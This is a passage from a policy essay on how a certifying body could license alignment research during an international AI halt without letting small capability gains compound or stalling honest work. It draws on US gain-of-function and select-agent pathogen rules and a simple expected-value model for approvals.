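Small gains can together undermine a halt even when each is too small for a typical test to detect. Suppose 40 licensed projects finish in a year and each cuts the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of 1.05, which is equivalent to less than three weeks of ordinary progress. If all the gains multiplied, the combined factor would be 1.05^40, or about 7. If half the projects duplicated the others, it would be about 2.7. Scher and colleagues assume a factor of 3 a year without a halt, so even with that duplication, licensed safety research alone could keep algorithms improving at almost the normal rate.

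Assuming a 5% gain from every project is pessimistic, because an evaluation or an interpretability study may contribute nothing. But a stricter ceiling for each project would not solve the problem. To hold the combined gain from 40 projects to a factor of 1.2, the body would have to limit each project's gain to less than half a percent, which nobody could measure.

Measuring the gains together would be more practical. Once a year, inspectors could train a small model with every new method from licensed projects, published or not, and compare it with a model trained without them. They should do the same for each company that holds several licences, since ten gains of 5% would compound to a factor of 1.6, which the company's rivals might never get. Small models could understate the gains at larger scale, so inspectors would need to leave a margin for error. The test would also produce the most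 efficient training recipe in the programme, which inspectors would have to guard closely.

If the combined gain exceeded the allowance for the year, states could lower the compute cap to compensate. Compensating for a factor of 1.2 would lower a cap of 10^24 FLOP to about 8.3 × 10^23. Countries with no licensed projects would then face tighter limits because of other countries' research, so it would be fairer to cut the licence holders' compute first.

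## Whether approval would slow alignment research, and how strict it should be

Every check for capability work that is disguised as alignment research, or that grows out of it, adds paperwork, measurements or delays for honest alignment groups. The argument against a demanding review is that it would do more damage than it prevents. Approval takes time, and much of the work of applying is the same for every applicant, so it burdens small groups most. Vague rules also deter people from work that the rules allow. Losing alignment research prolongs the danger, because states cannot safely end a halt until somebody has done that research.

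No one has licensed AI research in this way, so the best evidence comes from American controls on dangerous pathogens. American biologists have worked under both a pause that allowed exceptions and a permanent permit system.

### Whether delay matters during a halt

The harm from waiting for approval depends on how long the research takes. A six-month review makes a two-year project 25% longer. The alignment agents that Chen and colleagues tested worked for up to 48 hours on each problem, so a 30-day review would have taken at least 15 times as long as the research. Waits also add up when each project depends on the results of the last. Four such projects with six-month reviews would spend a total of two years waiting for approval.

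Supporters of a halt can reply that delay does little harm when nobody is racing. In ordinary competition, if a safety team waits six months, its company may already have released the model the team wanted to fix. During a halt the company would not be releasing such a model, so a late result would be about as useful as an early one. Scher and colleagues think a halt might have to last decades, and a two-year wait would be a small part of that time.

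The reply is correct about the race, but it assumes the halt will last. Carlsmith doubts that a coalition could maintain one for decades. If it collapsed after four years, the same two years of waiting would have used up half of it. Having AI systems do most of the alignment work would not remove the problem, because, as Carlsmith points out, the amount of time they have still matters. Outside algorithms would also keep improving, which would weaken the compute cap. Since nobody will know in advance how long a halt can last, a certifying body should treat time as scarce, because unnecessary delay could do serious harm if the halt is short, while unnecessary hurry over paperwork would do little harm if it is long.

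Whether lost alignment research prolongs the danger depends on what the research would have achieved. Yudkowsky and Soares expect little from today's researchers, so on their view a slow licensing office does almost no harm. People who expect alignment research to succeed should worry a great deal about such delays.

### The pause on gain-of-function research

In 2014 American government laboratories reported that staff had shipped live anthrax bacteria that should have been dead, found forgotten vials of smallpox virus, and contaminated a mild strain of bird flu with the deadly H5N1. None of these accidents involved experiments that make viruses more dangerous, but they revived the worries that the bird flu papers had raised two years earlier. On 17 October the White House paused new funding for "gain-of-function" research that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, MERS or SARS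 viruses more harmful to mammals or better at spreading between them through the air. (MERS and SARS are severe lung diseases caused by coronaviruses.) The health department, HHS, said the pause applied to any influenza virus, including mild ones.

Two kinds of work could continue during the pause. According to NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects*, researchers could still test naturally occurring viruses unless the tests were likely to make them more dangerous. The head of a funding agency could also grant an exception for research that was "urgently necessary" to protect public health or national security. Epstein (2025) stresses in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* that the work had to be urgent, so a necessary project did not qualify if it could wait for the new policy.

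The pause affected 21 projects already under way, and 10 of them, on flu or MERS, received exceptions over the following years. Francis Collins, then director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), gave these counts to the New York Times, according to Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over*. The other 11 could not resume with NIH money until NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) appeared on 19 December 2017, more than three years after the pause began.

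At first, officials stopped more than the rule required. According to the public radio station WFDD, the flu researcher Stacey Schultz-Cherry told a government committee that the order she received from NIH covered surveillance of circulating viruses. Other scientists objected to stopping work on a small-animal model of MERS while people were still catching the disease. Officials later made exceptions for MERS projects, which suggests they came to accept at least part of this complaint.

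When the pause ended, researchers had to resubmit their proposals, and Discover reported that some of the work was already out of date. Paul Duprex, a microbiologist at Boston University, said in CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* that colleagues' work had been in limbo and that much time had been spent justifying it. But a restriction can also push researchers towards a safer method they might otherwise have neglected. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who had led one of the bird flu studies, spent part of the pause looking for dangerous mutations in a system that contained no live virus.

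Under the new policy, HHS reviewed only four proposals in about seven years, which Epstein says surprised people who had helped write the policy. Two were projects that the pause had frozen, and HHS approved both after changes to reduce the risk and increase the benefit. It funded only the less dangerous parts of the third and refused the fourth. If these figures are comparable with Collins's, nine of the 11 frozen projects never came back for review. Their leaders may have changed methods, moved to other topics, or found that the new, narrower definition excluded their work. The number of formal refusals is therefore a poor measure of how much research a review prevents.

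For AI, the case is useful evidence of how officials apply exceptions under pressure. They granted many exceptions, but some came late, and the first orders covered work that nobody had meant to stop. The case does not show how much the pause set back research, because nobody compared these projects with similar ones that continued.

The American test for exceptions, which is urgency, would also suit alignment research badly. In a halt that might last years, hardly any single alignment project is urgent, even though the halt cannot safely end without such projects. If a treaty copied the American wording, officials could refuse almost every applicant by arguing that delay does little harm.

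Regulators can also stop granting exceptions. In 2025, after a new executive order, NIH suspended "dangerous gain-of-function research" and said it would consider no requests for exceptions. Staff at one of its institutes listed projects that might meet the definition, then removed those they judged did not meet it. Their superiors ordered them to submit the full list, according to an NIH statement in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*. This is the leadership's account, but it illustrates a problem with vague definitions. Officials are safe if they include a doubtful project but may have to defend leaving it off the list.

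### Research under the pathogen laws

After the anthrax letters of 2001, Congress passed two laws that tightened access to "select agents", a list of dangerous pathogens and toxins. Laboratories had to register, secure their premises and submit staff for background checks. *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act* (Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2010) compared American research on two of these agents, the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus, before and after the laws, counting papers, authors, institutions and research dollars. The study used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that the laws did not cover, for comparison.

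Research on both agents grew. More people published more papers, and more institutions took part. But each paper cost much more. Morse (2015), in *Pathogen Security*, gives the figures:

| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Rise in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacterium | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (not regulated) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

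Dias and colleagues describe this as a two- to fivefold increase. But the cost of a paper on *Klebsiella*, the control, also rose by half, which the pathogen laws cannot explain. Dividing by the control gives an increase of about 3.7-fold for anthrax and 1.5-fold for Ebola.

Even these smaller figures probably overstate the laws' effect. Morse, who worked at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and had helped design the first version of the rules, points out that the study did not account for changes in the kind of research. Animal experiments in high-security laboratories, for example, are expensive under any rules. Funding also surged after 2001. Because grants arrive years before the papers they pay for, the surge would have temporarily lowered the number of papers per dollar even without new laws.

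Researchers' accounts suggest that the rules probably caused some of the increase. According to Grant's *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, some researchers told Elizabeth Casman, who led the study, that their work now took twice as long. They had to record exact volumes even when they moved a sample between containers in the same laboratory. Lisa Hensley, a virologist at a US Army institute, said that in 1998 she waited about a month for permission to enter its most secure laboratory. By the time of the study, new staff waited six to nine months. The Army adds its own rules to the national ones, so other laboratories may have been quicker.

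The study gives less support to the fear that small groups would suffer most. Research spread to more institutions, although Dias and colleagues had expected it to become concentrated in a few. New funding may have hidden the burden, though, and many newcomers soon left the field. In a survey that Morse cites, about 40% of researchers working with the listed agents said they had to spend research funds on security upgrades.

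A treaty on AI might not bring any new money, in which case the fixed amount of time needed for each application would matter more. Suppose an application takes three months of one researcher's time. That is about 8% of a year's work for a university group of three but only 0.25% for a company team of a hundred. The freedom that the MIRI draft gives small runs would spare some small groups this work, but not those that need a monitored facility or a ruling on their method.

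There is some evidence that rules deter lawful work. A few prominent scientists publicly gave up research on the listed pathogens, and some curators reportedly destroyed their collections to avoid registering them. Morse warns that much of this evidence is anecdotal. In a later survey, many researchers worried that an accidental breach would damage their careers, although 93% agreed that the government should regulate these agents. Berger (2018) gathered information on the burden of pathogen rules and counted abandoned research and lost training among the indirect costs. A licensing office would not notice such losses, because they leave no rejected applications.

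Vagueness can also let risky work go unreviewed. Epstein contrasts the four proposals that HHS reviewed with a survey of biosafety professionals, in which 63 of 361 respondents said their institutions did research that might create enhanced pandemic pathogens. Either many respondents misunderstood the definition or most of this research never reached a reviewer. The MIRI draft doesn't define "materially" or "significantly", which could likewise discourage cautious researchers while doing little to restrain less cautious ones.

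It is also unclear how much the pathogen laws improved safety. From 2004 to 2010, laboratories reported no thefts of listed agents, and one confirmed loss in 3,412 shipments. But there is no comparable record from earlier years, so nobody can tell whether the laws prevented any thefts.

For AI, the study mainly shows that a field can grow under strict rules and still waste a lot of money. If licensing doubled the cost of each result and budgets stayed the same, alignment research would produce half as many results. Costs would probably rise less for large training runs, which already take place in guarded data centres, and more for cheap experiments that would have to move into them.

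### Weighing two kinds of mistake

Some delay and some refusals are worth accepting if they prevent enough harm. Let B be the benefit of approving a sound project and C the harm from approving a bad one, whether it is a disguised capability project or an honest one with dangerous results. If p is the probability that a project is sound, approval has an expected benefit of pB and an expected harm of (1 − p)C. The certifying body should therefore approve when pB > (1 − p)C, which is the same as:

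p > C / (B + C)

The body needs to be more than 50% confident if the harm equals the benefit, and more than 90% confident if the harm is nine times the benefit.

Consider an invented year with 200 applications, of which 180 are sound and 20 are bad. The certifying body can choose between two reviews:

| | Lenient review | Strict review |
|---|---|---|
| Sound projects approved | 153 | 108 |
| Sound projects refused | 27 | 72 |
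| Bad projects approved | 4 | 1 |
| Net value | 153B − 4C | 108B − C |

Strict review stops three more bad projects than lenient review and loses 45 more sound ones. It is better when 3C > 45B, or C > 15B. The rule for single projects gives the same answer. If lenient review approves everything that strict review approves, the two differ on 48 projects, of which 45, or 93.75%, are sound. When C = 15B, the rule requires a 15/16 probability that a project is sound, which is also 93.75%.

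With the same numbers, if C is less than about 1.7B, the body would do best to approve every application without review. If C is more than 108B, even the strict review does more harm than good, because its one mistake outweighs all its successes. Anyone who thinks C is that high should oppose licences for this kind of project, unless a much more accurate review is possible.

Delay shifts these boundaries. If strict review also takes longer, and each approved project loses a fifth of its value while it waits, the 108 sound projects are worth 86.4B, and strict review is better only if C exceeds about 22B.

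A certifying body would not know its error rates. It would eventually hear about some of the bad projects it approved, but it would hardly ever find out which refused projects were sound. Officials are also blamed for harmful approvals but not for useful research that their refusals prevented, so without some correction they will tend to become stricter than the evidence justifies. One remedy is to choose a few refused applications at random each year, only from projects too small to do much damage, then approve them and see how they turn out.

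### Why people disagree about the harm

Before ending its pause, the American government commissioned an assessment, about 1,000 pages long, of the risks and benefits of gain-of-function research. The biosecurity board (NSABB) discusses the assessment's limits in a draft of its *Recommendations for the Evaluation and Oversight of Proposed Gain-of-Function Research* (2016). There was too little data to estimate how often the relevant laboratory accidents happen, so the assessors mostly compared the risk of an altered virus with that of a natural one. They could describe the benefits only in words. Officials therefore had to set the rules without reliable values for either B or C.

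Even the comparison depended on which natural virus the assessors chose. An altered strain adds relatively little risk compared with the 1918 flu, which killed tens of millions of people, but the same experiment looks alarming compared with a mild strain. Reviewers of AI projects would face a similar choice. A modified model may add almost no danger compared with the strongest model in secret use at a company, but a great deal compared with models that anyone can download. Reviewers should normally compare it with the most capable system already available to the people who could obtain the modified model.

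The harm from a bad AI project is disputed for an additional reason, which is that some people think it includes human extinction. If C is infinite, the rule demands certainty, and the body can never approve anything. But a sound alignment project might prevent extinction, which would make B infinite as well. A more useful approach is to express both as changes in the probability of the same catastrophe. Let L be the loss if it happens, b the reduction in its probability from a sound project and c the increase from a bad one. Then B = bL and C = cL, and the loss cancels out:

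C / (B + C) = cL / (bL + cL) = c / (b + c)

The body then needs only the ratio of c to b. Suppose a sound project lowers the probability of catastrophe by one in 100,000. If a bad project raises it by one in 10,000, c is 10b and the lenient review is better. If a bad project raises it by one in 1,000, c is 100b and the strict review is only slightly better than approving nothing.

Nobody can estimate such small probabilities well, and informed people could easily disagree by more than a factor of ten. Much of this disagreement is about b. Someone who thinks present-day alignment research is nearly hopeless will find C many times larger than B even if the danger from each bad project is modest. So people who disagree about how strict officials should be may really disagree about whether alignment research works, and more evidence about bad projects won't settle that.

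The formula also treats each approval separately, but small capability gains can compound, so the tenth bad project may do more harm than the first. When the combined gain from licensed work nears the year's allowance, the body should get stricter about new training methods, even if the applications are no worse than before.

The harm from a mistaken approval, C, is easier to reduce than to estimate. Limiting the model's size, requiring a secure facility and reviewing work before publication all reduce it, so the body can accept a lower p. These safeguards also take time, but unlike a refusal, they let the research happen.

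### Ways to shorten the wait

A certifying body need not apply the same review to every project. Suppose it receives 200 small applications for which C is 2B and 200 large ones for which C is 100B, each group with the same 20 bad projects and the same error rates as before. Assuming for simplicity that B is equal for both groups, the results are:

| Policy | Small projects | Large projects | Total |
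|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient review for all | 145B | −247B | −102B |
| Strict review for all | 106B | 8B | 114B |
| Lenient for small, strict for large | 145B | 8B | 153B |

Sorting projects by risk raises the total by about a third compared with strict review for everyone, even if the reviewers' judgement doesn't improve. It would also give them more time for the large projects, where better judgement matters most.

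American pathogen rules moved in this direction after 2005. That year's rules applied the same controls to every listed agent, which Morse recounts made legitimate work on the less dangerous ones difficult. In 2009 the NSABB recommended that officials shorten the list or divide it by risk. An executive order followed in 2010, and a panel chose 13 agents for the tightest security. A treaty could divide projects by risk from the start and revise the boundaries every year.

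The boundaries should depend on what a project could produce, since dangerous work can fall under a harmless-sounding category. The NSABB listed surveillance and vaccine production as activities that would usually not need extra review. According to Epstein, the 2017 White House guidance turned these into outright exemptions, so even a study that produced a dangerous virus could avoid review if it belonged to one of these categories. A treaty could list evaluation and interpretability as usually low-risk, but still require review of any such project likely to make a model significantly more capable.

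Block licences would help with work that consists of many similar experiments. A block licence could approve a class of methods on named models, with a total compute budget and a requirement to stop if capability rises too far. The agents that Chen and colleagues tested made 1,601 attempts. If each attempt had needed an hour of official review, one person would have taken about 40 weeks to review them all. Runs that small would fall below the MIRI draft's training limits, but larger automated projects would not. Block licences would save the most time for the laboratories that run the most experiments, which are rarely small. They would also make a false approval more harmful, so the body should begin with a short licence and a small compute budget.

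Officials can meet any deadline by refusing applications they have not had time to read. The body should therefore publish its refusal rates along with its waiting times, and let applicants resubmit without losing their place in the queue. Officials also shouldn't be able to repeatedly reset the deadline by asking for more information.

With presumed approval, a project can begin if the deadline passes without a decision. For an application that nobody has read, the best estimate of p is the share of applications that are sound, which is 90% in the example. Presumed approval then makes sense only if C is less than 9B. The small projects above meet that condition but the large ones do not, so large projects should still need explicit approval. Organisations could abuse presumed approval by flooding the office with applications, especially if AI systems wrote them, so each organisation would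 need a limit on how many it could have pending.

Shared facilities would spread the fixed costs. One monitored site with cleared staff, secure equipment and resident inspectors could run experiments for university groups that have none of these. A visiting researcher would not have to wait six to nine months for clearance if a member of staff handled the model for her. The pathogen study offers slight evidence of such sharing. It found that military institutions collaborated more on live anthrax and Ebola after the laws, though the laws may not have been the reason. A shared site would have its own queue, and whoever allocated its time could favour friends or famous laboratories. Reserving some of the chips for small groups and drawing lots among adequate proposals would limit favouritism.

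Small applicants also need money and advice. Grants could cover the cost of compliance, so that a university group does not have to pay for cameras out of its research budget. The body could publish redacted versions of successful applications and give quick, binding answers on whether a project needs a licence. These answers would do the most to reduce the deterrent effect of vague rules, because a researcher with one in writing could stop worrying about an accidental breach.

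Tiers and quick answers should come first because they save time for both applicants and reviewers. Presumed approval is worth adding only after the body has enough experience to know which small projects are usually sound.

### Who should have to prove what

When the evidence is unclear, the outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof. Article II(2)(a) of the draft by Scher and colleagues creates a presumption that unauthorised training above the limits is aimed at superintelligence. This is reasonable for a very large run, because few organisations have the chips, none could use so many by accident, and one with an honest purpose could have applied for permission.

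This last reason depends on how well licensing works. If applications take two years, or if there is no procedure for approving a new method, an honest group might also become desperate or careless enough to exceed the limit. The presumption is weakest for a group that has applied, disclosed its plan and then made a small error in counting FLOP. States should stop the run immediately in either case, but they could give such a group a few weeks to produce its records before treating it as a superintelligence project.

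For new applications, there is a good argument for placing the burden of proof on developers. Scher and colleagues left a margin for error in their training limit because setting it too high could be disastrous. Carlsmith, discussing national regulation, would make it illegal to proceed with AI development that carries a meaningful risk of extinction unless a neutral third party certifies that it meets clear safety standards. He would expect the developer's safety case to be at least as detailed as those for nuclear power or commercial flight.

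That standard suits training a model more capable than any before it. Most alignment projects are nothing like this, and applying the standard to them would stop much useful work. For example, a group that wants to retrain an old model cannot prove that nobody will ever learn anything dangerous from the result.

Virologists raised a similar objection to the American rules, which covered research "reasonably anticipated" to create a dangerous pathogen. They said nobody can know a new virus's properties before making it. Epstein replies that reviewers have to rely on anticipation, because it is pointless to finish an experiment to learn whether it should have been done. An alignment group should likewise have to explain what it reasonably expects to happen and how it would notice if it were wrong.

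NIH attached a condition of this kind to a grant that supported coronavirus research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. NIH decided that the 2014 pause did not cover the work, but it required the researchers to stop and report if any of their engineered viruses grew to more than ten times the concentration of the original virus. An AI licence could similarly require a group to stop if a model's capabilities rose by more than the licence allowed. People still dispute whether the pause should have applied to the grant, which is a warning that regulators would still need to decide correctly which projects to approve, even though a stopping condition limits the damage from a wrong approval.

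Applicants should also have to show that their question is worth answering. The 2017 American policy requires that no safer method could answer the same question equally well. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch objected that researchers can always meet this test by choosing a narrow enough question, such as whether a particular strain could evolve to spread between ferrets. Only a dangerous experiment can answer that, but he doubted the answer would be very useful. An AI company could do the same by asking whether deception occurs in a model of exactly the size it wants to train.

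Officials should also bear part of the burden of proof. Below the reporting threshold, they should have to show that a project is restricted before stopping it. Above the threshold, if they refuse a group that has supplied the required measurements, they should state the harm they expect and the result that would change their minds. The group could then run a smaller experiment to find out who is right.
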